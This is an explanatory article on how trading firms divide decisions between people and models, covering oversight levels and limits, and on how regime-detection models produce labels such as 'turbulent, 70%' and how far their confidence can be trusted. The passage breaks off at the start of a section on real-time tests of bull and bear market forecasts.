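# Who Decides in Trading and Risk Management: Dividing Decisions Between People and Models

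## What is there to divide between people and models?

A trading model is a computer program that takes in market data and returns an estimate someone can act on, such as where a price is heading, how much a portfolio could lose, or whether the market is calm or turbulent. Banks, hedge funds and asset managers use these models to buy and sell securities and to manage risk, which means keeping possible losses within what the firm can bear. Models range from a few lines of statistics to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal using tools such as a data feed or an order-entry program. A firm that uses any of these models has to settle which decisions the model makes, which ones people make, and when one may overrule the other. The recognised authority to make a given decision is called a decision right.

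### One trade from data to exit

A hypothetical fund holds $40 million of shares in large companies. Its trades begin with data such as prices, trading volumes, company accounts and news. A model reduces the data to a signal, an output that bears on whether to buy, sell or hold. Position sizing then sets the amount to trade, since a forecast that shares will rise does not determine whether to buy $4 million of them or $40 million. Next, the fund places an order, an instruction to a broker or exchange that specifies the security, whether to buy or sell it, the quantity and often a price. After buying, the fund monitors the position and eventually exits it, perhaps because the shares have reached a target price or because losses have reached a preset level (a "stop").

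Four jobs are involved in this sequence. The portfolio manager decides what the fund should own and how much of it. The trader carries out the orders, for instance by splitting a large sale into pieces to avoid pushing the price down. On a bank's trading desk, one person often does both jobs. The risk manager works out how much the whole portfolio could lose and asks for cuts if that exceeds the firm's limits. The model developer may never handle an individual trade, but affects all of them by choosing the data, building and testing the program, and retraining it when it becomes outdated.

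Suppose the fund's model outputs "turbulent, 70%" and a proposal to sell half the shares. "Turbulent" is a market-condition label, or regime, which is a model's name for the current state of the market. The 70% is a confidence level, the probability that the model assigns to its own output. This is different from a statistical confidence interval, which is a range around an estimate. Models usually derive both the label and the confidence level from recent price movements.

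A risk limit, a cap on exposure or loss that a trader or system may not exceed without permission, may determine whether the fund has to do anything. Many firms express such limits in value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, such as 1%. A fund with a one-day VaR of $1 million at the 1% level should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year, but VaR does not measure how much more.

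The simplest way to compute VaR assumes that daily returns follow a bell curve centred on zero. Then

VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

where V is the value of the portfolio, σ is the standard deviation of its daily returns (roughly, the size of an ordinary day's move), and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations beyond which a bell curve has 1% of its area on the losing side. With σ at 1%, the fund's $40 million gives a VaR of $932,000. If turbulence doubles σ to 2%, VaR doubles to $1,864,000, although nobody has traded. A fund with a limit of $1.5 million is now in breach, and selling half the shares brings VaR back to $932,000. So the proposal has some arithmetic behind it. It could still be a bad idea: the market may not really be turbulent, and selling $20 million of shares costs money.

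### The business, the risk function and audit

Banks sort the people around such a decision into "three lines of defence". *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors, describes the first line as the business line, which owns the risk it incurs and has to manage it. This line includes traders, portfolio managers and usually the developers of trading models. The second line is the risk management function, which measures and reports risk across the whole bank independently of the business, alongside the compliance function, which looks after legal risk. Independence matters because a trader whose pay rises with profits has a reason to think a risky position is fine. The third line is internal audit, whose reviews give the board assurance that the arrangement works.

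A bank's board sets its risk appetite together with senior management and the chief risk officer. The Basel Committee defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk the bank is willing to assume, decided in advance. Risk limits then allocate that total to business lines and kinds of risk. A desk's VaR limit of $1.5 million is therefore a small part of a decision the board made long before any model gave the label "turbulent".

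The Institute of Internal Auditors revised its version of the three lines model in July 2026. Its risk specialists support management with expertise, monitoring and challenge, as Mims explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026). The Basel Committee's language is stronger, because it defines risk management to include limiting and controlling risks. On the morning of the 70% output, the portfolio manager could go ahead over the objections of a risk manager who may only challenge the decision, but not if the risk manager may refuse the trade. Knowing that a firm's risk managers belong to the "second line" is not enough to tell which of these powers they have. The auditors' role is clearer, because the Institute's model gives them no decision-making authority. They may criticise the sale afterwards but cannot approve or halt it.

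All this describes large organisations. The Basel Committee wants banks to apply its principles in proportion to their size and complexity, and a small fund may have one risk officer and no audit department.

### Six rights inside one decision

"Who decided to sell?" sounds like a question with one answer. In the invented fund the decision contains at least six separate rights:

- to propose the sale and its size;
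- to approve the proposal, amend it or turn it down;
- to execute it, which includes choosing when and where to send the orders;
- to stop it part-way and cancel whatever remains unsold;
- to set the limits within which anyone may trade;
- to change the model, by altering its data, code or settings or by retiring it.

The rights to set limits and to change the model affect far more than one trade. A risk manager who lowers the VaR limit from $1.5 million to $900,000 forces the fund to sell even in a calm market, without proposing a sale. A developer who adjusts the model so that it outputs "turbulent" more readily can have much the same effect, and fewer people are likely to notice.

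The reasoning for splitting up such rights predates AI agents by decades. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who take the important decisions bear little of the financial outcome. They broke a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the decision-makers' performance). Because the same people usually initiate and implement, Fama and Jensen grouped those two steps as decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They hypothesised that where those who manage decisions do not bear the main financial risk, surviving organisations give management and control to different people. One person may still manage some decisions and control others, but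 no one has exclusive power to both manage and control the same decision.

They allowed for an exception when only one or two people have the detailed knowledge a decision needs and that knowledge is hard to pass on. It is then efficient to let those people both manage and control the decision, and making them the owners as well protects against abuse. For example, someone trading only their own savings doesn't need a committee's approval.

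Most of the six rights fit this scheme. Proposing and executing are decision management, and approving is ratification. Setting a limit ratifies in advance every trade below the cap. Stopping fits badly because monitoring, in Fama and Jensen's sense, works through measurement and reward, which is too slow when a fund is selling the wrong shares. Changing the model is a new decision with its own four steps.

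A model bears none of the losses it causes, so under Fama and Jensen's 1983 theory it looks like an extreme case of the manager who needs a separate controller. But Fama and Jensen were worried about people who pursue their own interests at the owners' expense, and a statistical model has no salary to protect, though the people who build or sell it do. The more ordinary danger with a model is that it repeats errors quickly. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulation worldwide, also seems to have moved away from comparing AI to staff. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board's final guidance of October 2026 dropped a line from the draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It instead tells them to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected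 ways. That is still a reason for separate control, though a different one from Fama and Jensen's.

Having a person approve a model's proposal is useful only if that person can judge it, and a portfolio manager may not know why the model returned 70% rather than 40%. One response is for people to control the limits within which the model operates instead of approving each output.

The American stock exchange Nasdaq lets a model set the waiting time for an order type called Dynamic M-ELO, within limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the order type in September 2023, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) described it in its 2025 report on AI in capital markets. Orders of this type must wait briefly before they can trade. The wait used to be fixed at 10 milliseconds. Now a reinforcement-learning model, which learns from the results of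 its earlier choices, uses more than 140 data points to decide every 30 seconds whether to lengthen or shorten the wait for each security. No person approves the individual changes. In most market conditions, though, the model can change the wait by only 0.25 or 0.50 milliseconds at a time, within a range of 0.25 to 2.50 milliseconds, and a protective mechanism sets it to 12 milliseconds during the most volatile moments of the day. Nasdaq also specified which changes to the model, beyond ordinary retraining, would need further approval.

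So the model may choose and apply a holding period, but it may not widen its own range or redesign itself. The SEC accepted that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict the exact holding period at a given moment, but it approved the rule change, noting that Nasdaq had "precisely articulated" the permitted changes and their limits, and had supplied explainability tests and an assessment of the scope for manipulation. A wait of a few milliseconds matters much less than the sale of $20 million of shares, and the case does not show that limits alone would be enough for the larger decision.

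Decision rights can also be divided within a single trade. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a report on the trading agents of a company called Hygentra, describes models that output the security, the direction, the stop and the target price within a framework that a person has configured. The models do not output the position size, and a separate engine executes the entries and exits. An investor who hears only that "an AI trades the account" would get a different impression, and the report sensibly advises investors to ask for this breakdown before they hand over money.

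### Four levels of human involvement

Regulators describe the same division in coarser terms. On 25 May 2026 IOSCO published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) explains that the tools are non-binding and cover AI from older machine learning to agents. One tool sorts AI systems into four levels by how much a person is involved in each output, according to a bulletin on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The proposal to halve the fund's $40 million position shows how the levels differ.

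| Level | What happens to the proposal | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | The portfolio manager treats it as advice and may sell half, a quarter or nothing. The system cannot act on it. | The fund keeps $40 million of shares. |
| Human-in-the-loop | The system prepares the orders and sends them only if the manager approves. | The fund keeps $40 million of shares. |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system announces the sale and goes ahead unless the manager objects within, say, ten minutes. | The fund sells $20 million of shares. |
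| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system sells at once, and the manager finds out from the trade record. | The fund sells $20 million of shares. |

The right-hand column matters most financially. Suppose the manager is on a flight and the market falls 5% that afternoon. The fund loses $2 million under either of the top two levels, but $1 million under the bottom two if it sold before the fall. If the market had risen 5% instead, selling early would have cost the fund $1 million in gains. A firm choosing between in-the-loop and on-the-loop is therefore choosing whether it would rather miss a good proposal or act on a bad one when nobody is watching. The length of the veto period also matters, because an attentive manager has time to look at the news in ten minutes, while a ten-second veto is close to a formality.

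A human-in-control system has the right only to propose. An in-the-loop system can also execute its proposals once a person approves them. An on-the-loop system can execute without approval, but a person has the right to stop it. An out-of-the-loop system needs no person for the output in question. Nasdaq's timer is at this last level, even though it has tight limits.

Outside IOSCO's scheme, "human in the loop", the best known of these phrases, has a much looser meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses may simply serve as further training data. A software vendor could use the phrase for a product in which people label old examples but approve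 no trades.

A firm can also use more than one level for the same model. The fund could let its model trim positions by up to 5% on its own and require approval for anything larger, such as the halving. In its October guidance, the Financial Stability Board similarly said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA.

The four levels classify what happens to a single output, so they cover the rights to approve, execute and stop, but not the rights to set limits or change the model. A fund could truthfully describe its system as human-in-the-loop while a developer changes what counts as turbulent without anyone's approval. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and IOSCO suggest that, for generative AI, keeping someone accountable for the whole process matters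 more than checking individual outputs.

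## How does a model produce a market-condition label and a confidence level?

Several kinds of model could produce the fund's output of "turbulent, 70%", and the 70% would mean something different in each. Its meaning is clearest in a Markov-switching model, also called a hidden Markov model. This model assumes that the market is always in one of a few states. Nobody can observe the state, but returns are more spread out in some states than in others, so recent returns are evidence about which state the market is in.

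The approach became popular in economics after Hamilton (1989) published *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*. Hamilton used it to estimate, from US output after the Second World War, when the economy had switched between growth and contraction, and suggested that the result could serve as an objective criterion for defining recessions. Hidden Markov models already existed, notably in speech recognition. According to *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005), Hamilton's contribution was a step-by-step calculation that gives the probability of each state and also produces what a modeller needs to estimate the model.

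### States, transitions and returns

A simple version for daily share returns has two states, calm and turbulent. Suppose that returns average zero in both, with a standard deviation of 0.8% in the calm state and 2.4% in the turbulent one. If returns follow a bell curve within each state, the density of a return r in state s is

f_s(r) = 1 / (σ_s √(2π)) × exp(−r² / (2σ_s²))

where σ_s is that state's standard deviation. The density measures how readily the state produces a return of about that size. A fall of 2.4% is three standard deviations from the average in a calm market and only one in a turbulent market, so it points to turbulence. A fall of 1% is unremarkable in either.

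The model also needs transition probabilities, the chances of staying in a state or leaving it from one day to the next. Suppose a calm market has a 0.98 probability of staying calm and a turbulent market has a 0.95 probability of staying turbulent. Calm spells then last 50 trading days on average (1 ÷ 0.02) and turbulent spells last 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). Over the long run, the market is turbulent on about 29% of days (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05)). That is a reasonable starting probability of turbulence when no return data are available.

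"Markov" refers to the assumption that once today's state is known, earlier states don't help predict tomorrow's. In this model, a turbulent spell that has lasted three months is no more likely to end tomorrow than one that began yesterday. This is a strong simplification, and some versions relax it by letting the transition probabilities depend on other data. Hamilton notes that most applications keep them fixed because history contains too few switches between states to estimate a more complex model.

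### Predict, then update

Every day the filter, as Hamilton's calculation is known, starts from yesterday's probability of turbulence, q, and revises it in two steps. It first allows for the chance that the state changed overnight:

q′ = 0.95 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q)

Then it uses today's return, r, to update the prediction by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

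new q = q′ f_T(r) / [q′ f_T(r) + (1 − q′) f_C(r)]

where T stands for turbulent and C for calm.

Suppose yesterday's probability of turbulence was 10%. The prediction for today is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.113, or 11.3%. Then the market falls 2.4%. With returns measured in percentage points, the density of that return is 0.1008 in the turbulent state and 0.00554 in the calm state, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The updated probability is

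0.113 × 0.1008 / (0.113 × 0.1008 + 0.887 × 0.00554) = 0.699

or about 70%. The next day the market does not move at all. A return of exactly zero is three times as likely in the calm state, because the calm bell curve is three times as tall in the middle, and the probability falls to about 40%.

| Day | Return | Probability of turbulence before the return | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
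| Yesterday | | | 10.0% |
| Today | −2.4% | 11.3% | 69.9% |
| Tomorrow | 0.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% |

So the fund's 70% may depend largely on one day's trading. The direction of the move doesn't affect it, because the formula squares the return, and a rise of 2.4% would give the same 69.9%. With these settings, a move of more than about 1.26% in either direction is evidence of turbulence, and a smaller move is evidence of calm.

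The result is sensitive to the settings. If the calm state had a standard deviation of 1.0% instead of 0.8%, the same day's fall would lift the probability to 36%, and the fund would probably still call the market calm. The true standard deviations, if they exist, are unknown, so modellers estimate them from past returns, together with the transition probabilities. The denominator of the update formula measures how likely each day's return was under the model before it happened. Multiplying these values over the whole record gives the model's likelihood, and a computer adjusts the settings to maximise it.

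The search can settle on a poor answer, so Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, ran it from ten starting points and kept the best result. They fitted a two-state model to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and refitted it every day on the latest 3,000 days of returns. In every 3,000-day window, the more volatile state had at least twice the standard deviation of the quieter one. This supports the idea that there are two kinds of market, although the estimates drifted over the decades.

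The 70% describes today. The forecast is 67% for tomorrow and about 38% for 20 trading days ahead, because the transition probabilities move every forecast back towards the long-run probability of 29%. Shu and colleagues avoid the word "prediction" for this reason. A strategy based on such labels works only if a state lasts long enough after the model has identified it.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

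The updated probabilities in the table are all filtered probabilities, since each uses only the returns available at the time. When later returns arrive, an analyst can revise the estimate for an earlier day, which gives a smoothed probability. In the example, the flat day's return lowers the probability that the market was turbulent on the day of the fall from 69.9% (filtered) to 46.3% (smoothed). If a second fall of 2.4% had followed instead, the smoothed probability would have been 96.8%.

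The smoothed probability is the better estimate of what happened, so an economic historian should prefer it. A portfolio manager deciding what to do on the evening of the fall can't use it, because it depends on data from later days. Testing a trading strategy on old data with smoothed probabilities therefore lets the simulated fund trade on information it would not yet have had. Charts of past regimes often make a model look better than it is in the same way, because they use later data to shade the turbulent period from its first day.

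Shu and colleagues measured the gap for the crash of early 2020 using a jump model, an alternative to Hamilton's model that penalises switching. They compared labels from a model fitted to data up to the end of 2020 with labels produced day by day. The daily labels marked both the start and the end of the crash about half a month late.

Waiting a little for more data can be a sensible compromise if the decision allows it. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2014) describes recession probabilities that the website Econbrowser has published every quarter since 2005. Each is a smoothed probability that uses one additional quarter of data, though a trading desk can rarely wait that long. The calculation uses only the output figures released by then, and nobody revises the result afterwards, so comparing these probabilities with the official recession dates is a fair test.

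Hindsight can also enter less visibly through the Viterbi algorithm, which many studies use to find the single most probable sequence of states for a stretch of data. If the stretch ends today and the analyst keeps only the last state, as Shu and colleagues did with their hidden Markov model, the label uses no future returns. Gupta, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *A forest of opinions*, decoded a whole test period at once. Returns from later in the period can then change the labels of earlier days, which makes the labels more like smoothed probabilities than filtered ones.

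Filtered probabilities also reflect later data if the analyst has estimated the standard deviations from the full record, including the crash. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026), which uses a hidden Markov model to steer a portfolio, prevents another leak of later data. Before filtering, it puts its eight inputs on a common scale using averages and standard deviations from the training period only.

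### Where the names and the number of states come from

The estimation procedure only separates state 1 from state 2. A person, or a rule that a person wrote, has to add a name such as "turbulent". Shu and colleagues name the states of their hidden Markov model by volatility and those of their jump model by cumulative return, calling the better-performing state "bull" and the other "bear". The model in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* has three states. "Crisis" is the one with the highest average VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices. Of the other two, "Bull" is the one with the higher average share return and "Bear" is the one with the lower. In the training period, the volatility of shares in the three states was 9.4%, 18.1% and 44.4% a year, so the ordering was clear. However, "Bear" means only that the state had the lower average return of those two, which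 is less than the word suggests to most investors.

The numbering can also change when someone re-estimates the model. State 2 may be turbulent in January's version and calm in February's. Statisticians call this label switching. A program set to sell in state 2 would then sell in calm markets. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) describes a remedy by Hirsa, Xu and Malhotra that matches each new set of states to the previous set before passing on any labels.

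Choosing the number of states is difficult. The usual statistical test for whether an extra parameter improves a model doesn't work here, because if there is really only one state, the probability of moving to another has no true value to estimate. Other criteria weigh the quality of the fit against the number of parameters, but they often favour more states than researchers want to use. In *ASRI* (2026), a study of a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, the fit improved with each added state from two to four, yet all three versions detected three out of four crises. The paper uses three states for practical reasons. A two-state model would have treated every period that was not calm the same way, and a fourth state only split the moderate state in half. Shu and colleagues used two states because that model was easier to interpret and more stable.

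These are reasonable grounds, but the confidence level then depends on a choice that its user may never hear about. The probabilities of the listed states must add up to 100%, so if the fund added a "crisis" state to its model, some of today's 70% would move there without any change in the market. A two-state model also cannot indicate that the market is in neither state. In the worked example, a fall of 8% would push the probability of turbulence to almost exactly 100%, although even the turbulent state should produce a move that large on fewer than one day in a thousand. A sensible user would conclude from such a day that the model is wrong about turbulent markets.

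### Threshold rules and labels without hindsight

Many firms and researchers use a cut-off instead of hidden states. *Generating Alpha* (Pillai, Ajith and Sumesh, 2026) averages a share's daily returns over the past 20 days and labels the market for that share bullish if the average is positive and bearish otherwise. *Bitcoin Price Direction Prediction via Regime-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion* (2026) splits days at the median of recent volatility. It uses this rule instead of machine learning because machine learning might have fitted noise in the short training period and would have been harder to interpret. Anyone can check such a rule with a spreadsheet, but a median split always puts half the days in the high-volatility group, even if the whole period was calm.

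A threshold rule gives a label without a confidence level, so 20-day averages of +0.001% and +1% are both "bullish". Some systems also report a score. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the 30-day return by its daily standard deviation and compresses the result into the range from −1 to +1. A 30-day rise of only about 0.87 daily standard deviations, less than one ordinary day's move, gives a score of 0.7. That rise could easily be noise, but the score is easy to mistake for a 70% probability.

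Hindsight can distort even rules this simple, because somebody has to choose the cut-off. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Hygentra's October 2026 study of its own trading agents, shows how to avoid this. The study sorts 2,627 trades by the state of the bitcoin market on the day of each trade. It labels the direction "up" or "down" according to the return over the past seven days. For volatility, it takes the standard deviation of the past 30 daily returns and checks whether this falls in the lowest, middle or highest third of all earlier values. The set of earlier values grows by one each day, so analysts call it an expanding window. If the study had used thirds of the complete record, whether a day in March counted as volatile would have depended partly on prices from August.

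The study gives each trade the previous calendar day's label. A day's own label depends on its closing price, which does not exist yet when an agent opens a position at noon.

These precautions made the labels uneven. Of the 207 days with a label, 112 had low volatility, 61 middle and 34 high, whereas splitting the complete record into thirds would have put 69 days in each group. The window opened on 1 February 2026 and bitcoin fell 14% on 5 February, so the study compared most later days with an unusually volatile start. In the first week, "the highest third" meant the top one or two of a handful of values. A longer price history before the first trade would have helped. The labels also describe bitcoin alone, although the agents traded other cryptocurrencies and a little gold, silver and oil.

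### Clustering and jump models

Clustering uses several measurements at once. The analyst describes each day or month with a list of numbers, such as volatility, recent return and interest rates, and puts them on a common scale. The most common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each period to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. A new period takes the label of the nearest centre.

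Oliveira, Sandfelder and colleagues (2025), in *Tactical Asset Allocation with Macroeconomic Regime Detection*, use k-means clustering to group months into regimes, based on more than 100 monthly series on the US economy. They run the algorithm twice, first to put abnormal months in their own regime and then to divide up the ordinary ones. Plain k-means gives no probabilities, so they convert each month's distances to the cluster centres into probabilities, giving nearer centres higher ones.

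This kind of confidence measures how closely a day resembles each market condition, and it depends on how distances are converted into percentages. Suppose today lies at distance 1 from the turbulent centre and distance 3 from the calm one. Weighting each centre by one divided by its distance gives turbulence 75%. Dividing by the squared distance, which is equally reasonable, gives 90%. Neither calculation uses data on how often days like this turned out to belong to a turbulent period.

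K-means also ignores the order of the days, so its labels can flip back and forth. Hidden Markov models use transition probabilities that are meant to prevent this, but they often fail to do so in financial data. *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* (2024) attributes their frequent false alarms to noisy returns, short histories and the rarity of some regimes. Labels can flip easily, as in the worked example, which goes from 10% to 70% to 40% in two days.

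The statistical jump model deals with the problem by charging for each switch. It chooses the centres and the sequence of labels together, so as to minimise

Σ ½ ‖x_t − θ_s(t)‖² + λ × (number of switches)

where x_t is the list of measurements for day t, θ_s(t) is the centre of the state assigned to that day, and λ is the jump penalty. The first part is the total misfit between the days and their centres. With λ at zero the method is ordinary k-means. With a very large λ it never switches at all.

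Suppose λ is 50 and the market enters a period in which each day fits the turbulent centre better by 5 units. After ten days, relabelling the period as turbulent would reduce the misfit by 50 units but add a penalty of 50. On the eleventh day the reduction exceeds the penalty, so the model switches and labels the whole period turbulent, back to the first day. This explains the late labels of 2020. The live label changes only after the evidence has built up, but the historical record later shows the switch in the right place.

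Shu and colleagues counted how often each method changed its live label for the S&P 500 between 1982 and 2023.

| Method | Smoothing | Switches per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | none | 8.5 |
| Hidden Markov model | average of labels over 20 days | 2.0 |
| Jump model | λ = 0 (k-means) | 9.7 |
| Jump model | λ = 5 | 2.7 |
| Jump model | λ = 35 | 0.8 |
| Jump model | λ = 150 | 0.4 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the hidden Markov model received raw daily returns, while the jump model received three smoothed measures of risk and return. Shu and colleagues say the two perform similarly when both receive only the returns. But without a penalty, the jump model switched more often than the hidden Markov model despite having smoother inputs, so the penalty must account for most of the jump model's stability.

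Stable labels can still be wrong, and someone has to choose λ. Shu and colleagues reset it every month to the value that would have given their trading strategy the best return for its risk over the previous eight years. Their model's "bear" label therefore tends to reflect a definition of a bear market that would have been useful to that strategy.

The standard jump model, like k-means, outputs a single label without a probability. An extension, the continuous jump model, instead outputs a probability for each state. Shu and colleagues found that using this extension made no significant difference to a strategy that was always either fully invested or fully out of the market.

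### Classifiers trained on past labels

A supervised classifier, unlike the methods so far, needs examples of correct answers. It learns from labeled past days, then assigns labels to new days. Market data doesn't come with labels, so someone has to write them, usually with hindsight.

Gupta and colleagues use hindsight to create what they call "oracle" labels. They mark a period as bullish or bearish if the index moved more than 15% between a peak and a trough, and add a neutral zone of seven trading days on either side of each turning point. They then train the classifier to predict the next day's label from information available today. Using hindsight is legitimate here because future data determines only the labels the classifier learns from, not the inputs it uses. The latest months are hard to label because nobody can tell whether a 10% fall is the start of a bear market until it continues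 or reverses.

One of their classifiers combines many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and returns the label with the most votes. In such a system, "70%" can simply mean that 70 out of 100 trees voted for turbulence. Other classifiers add up scores and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. In both cases, the number expresses confidence that the day fits the hand-made definition. A classifier could assign 95% confidence that a day belongs to a decline of 15% or more, but it would not flag a market that swung sharply and ended near where it started.

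Firms can turn a probability into a label in more than one way. *Generating Alpha* uses a classifier to predict the direction of the next day's return and converts its probability into a yes or no. With a 50% cut-off, probabilities of 51% and 99% give the same output. *Scale or speed?* (2026) applies a stricter rule to both its classifiers and a hidden Markov model. The rule averages recent probabilities, giving more weight to the latest, and switches the label only when a new state has the highest average, exceeds a set confidence level and stays ahead for a required number of observations. If a rule required two days in a row above 50%, the fund's model would never have labelled the market turbulent, because its probability of turbulence fell from 70% to 40% by the next evening.

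### Language models that name a regime

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can name a market regime when asked. *PortBench* (2026), a set of test questions for such models, tells the model that a fund tracking the S&P 500 has risen 3.1% in 60 days, that the fund's volatility is 12.9% and that the VIX is at 13.47. The model must choose between bull, bear, sideways and crisis. The answer key says "sideways", though "bull" would also be defensible. No formula connects the figures to the label, and the person who writes the prompt chooses which labels are available.

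If a model isn't given a fixed list of labels, its label can be almost anything. In *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), an AI agent covering the wider economy described conditions as "late-cycle with stagflationary risk", with medium-high confidence, and the system passed this to all later agents. This kind of description can reflect facts that a return series leaves out, such as a fall in employment. It is also much harder to check, because there is no agreed set of past months that fit it.

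"Medium-high" is text that the model wrote, and so is "70%" when a language model supplies the figure. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that these models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they do. The paper argues for a rival type of model trained on numerical data, which is a reason to read its criticism with caution, but its description of where the number comes from is fair. Unless someone adds a separate calculation, the number isn't based on a count of past successes or a comparison of densities.

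Instructions can also change the probabilities a model reports. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) gives two agents identical economic data and asks each for a probability distribution over regimes. One agent's prompt tells it to put more weight on inflation, and the other's on employment. Any difference between their probabilities comes from those instructions. The study sets the models to give the same answer each time to the same prompt, which makes the figures repeatable but no better founded. The agents also give confidence scores for their investment signals, but the study uses these only for diagnosis and not in the portfolio calculation.

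Another approach is to combine the answers of several agents. Pei and colleagues use three, which analyze prices, activity on cryptocurrency networks, and economic news and sentiment. Each agent labels the market bull, volatile or bear, and the system adds up the weights of the agents that agree. An agent's weight depends largely on its past contribution to returns. If agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 answer "volatile" and the third answers "bull", the agreement score is 0.7, and the system relies less on the agents' joint portfolio than it would if all three had agreed. This score is more informative than a single model's stated confidence, provided that the agents can make mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same language model may well share its mistakes, so the score could be high even when all three are wrong.

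Some systems pass on the market-condition label without its confidence level when a trading decision is made. In *MemTrial* (2026), a study of portfolio agents with a memory of past trades, the prompt gives the "detected market regime" as "high-volatility" and instructs the language model to refine its buy and sell signals accordingly. The prompt includes no probability, so it would read the same whether the detector gave the label a 51% or a 99% probability.

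## How far can the stated confidence be trusted?

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, turbulence should occur on about 70% of the days to which the model gave a 70% chance of turbulence. A single day can't show whether the model is well calibrated, because a 70% forecast allows for either outcome. An analyst therefore groups many past forecasts by stated probability and counts the outcomes in a reliability table. This one covers 800 days of an invented model.

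| Stated probability of turbulence | Days | Turbulent days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

The model is about right when it gives turbulence a low probability, but badly overconfident when it gives a high one. Of the 100 days to which it gave an 80% chance of turbulence, 55 were turbulent. A fund that sold shares on each of those days would have expected to sell needlessly on about 20 of them, but would have done so on 45.

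The Brier score condenses such a record into one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_t − o_t)²

where N is the number of days, p_t is the stated probability for day t, and o_t is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score. For the 100 days at 80%, the score is (55 × 0.2² + 45 × 0.8²) ÷ 100 = 0.31. A forecast of 50% on each of those days would have scored 0.25, so the model did worse than a coin toss when it was most confident.

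A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Turbulence occurred on 195 of the 800 days, or 24%. A program that output 24% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped the fund tell turbulent days from calm ones. Its Brier score would have been 0.184. The overconfident model is still better, with a score of 0.168 over the whole period.

### Testing a forecast of something nobody observes

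The table assumes that someone knew which days were turbulent, but the state in a hidden Markov model is never observed. Kole and van Dijk (2013), in *How to Identify and Forecast Bull and Bear Markets?*, point out that this rules out the standard tests for comparing forecasts, which assume that the outcome eventually becomes known. Economists who forecast American recessions can use the dates published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, but bull and bear markets have no generally accepted chronology. Smoothed probabilities can't replace one, because they come from the same model as the filtered probabilities, and comparing the two mostly tests whether the model is consistent with itself.

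To test the model's confidence, an analyst can define an event that anyone can check, such as "the standard deviation of daily returns over the next 20 trading days will exceed 1.5%". The fund's 70% describes only today's state, so it is not a forecast of that event. To get a testable probability, the analyst would simulate thousands of 20-day paths from the model and calculate the share whose standard deviation exceeds 1.5%.

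*Scale or speed?* tests forecasts against an event of this kind. It uses American share returns from 2005 to 2025 to forecast whether volatility over the next 21 trading days will be low, medium or high. A classifier given the filtered probabilities of a hidden Markov model reached a balanced accuracy of 56.1%. (Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates for the three groups, so guessing gives 33%.) A simple regression on past volatility reached 56.2%, and assuming that next month would fall in the same group as the past month gave 55.8%. The volatility group was thus quite predictable, but mostly because volatility persists, and the hidden Markov model added very little.

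Persistence also means there is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Consecutive daily forecasts of a 20-day event cover almost the same days, so a year of 250 forecasts contains only about 12 separate periods. Regimes can last far longer than 20 days. If the 100 days at 80% in the invented table were independent, the observed 55% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to rule out good calibration. If they came from five episodes, and all the days in an episode had the same outcome, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the model's 80% could be right.

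### What real-time tests found

In *Predictability of Bull and Bear Markets*, Haase and Neuenkirch (2021) made 820 weekly forecasts for the S&P 500 from October 2004 to July 2020. They updated the probabilities every week, re-estimated the models every 13 weeks and allowed for publication lags and revisions in the economic data. To judge the forecasts, they dated the bear markets afterwards, starting each at a peak followed by a fall of at least 10% and ending it at a trough followed by a rise of at least 15%. This rule gives seven bear markets totalling 141 weeks, 58 of them in the decline of 2007–2008.

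They compared a plain two-state Markov-switching model with a one-year moving average of returns and with 30 combinations of more elaborate models, which use up to 115 economic and financial series. The counts below are calculated from the hit rates they report. A "bear call" is a week in which the model's probability of a bear market exceeded 50% or the moving average was negative.

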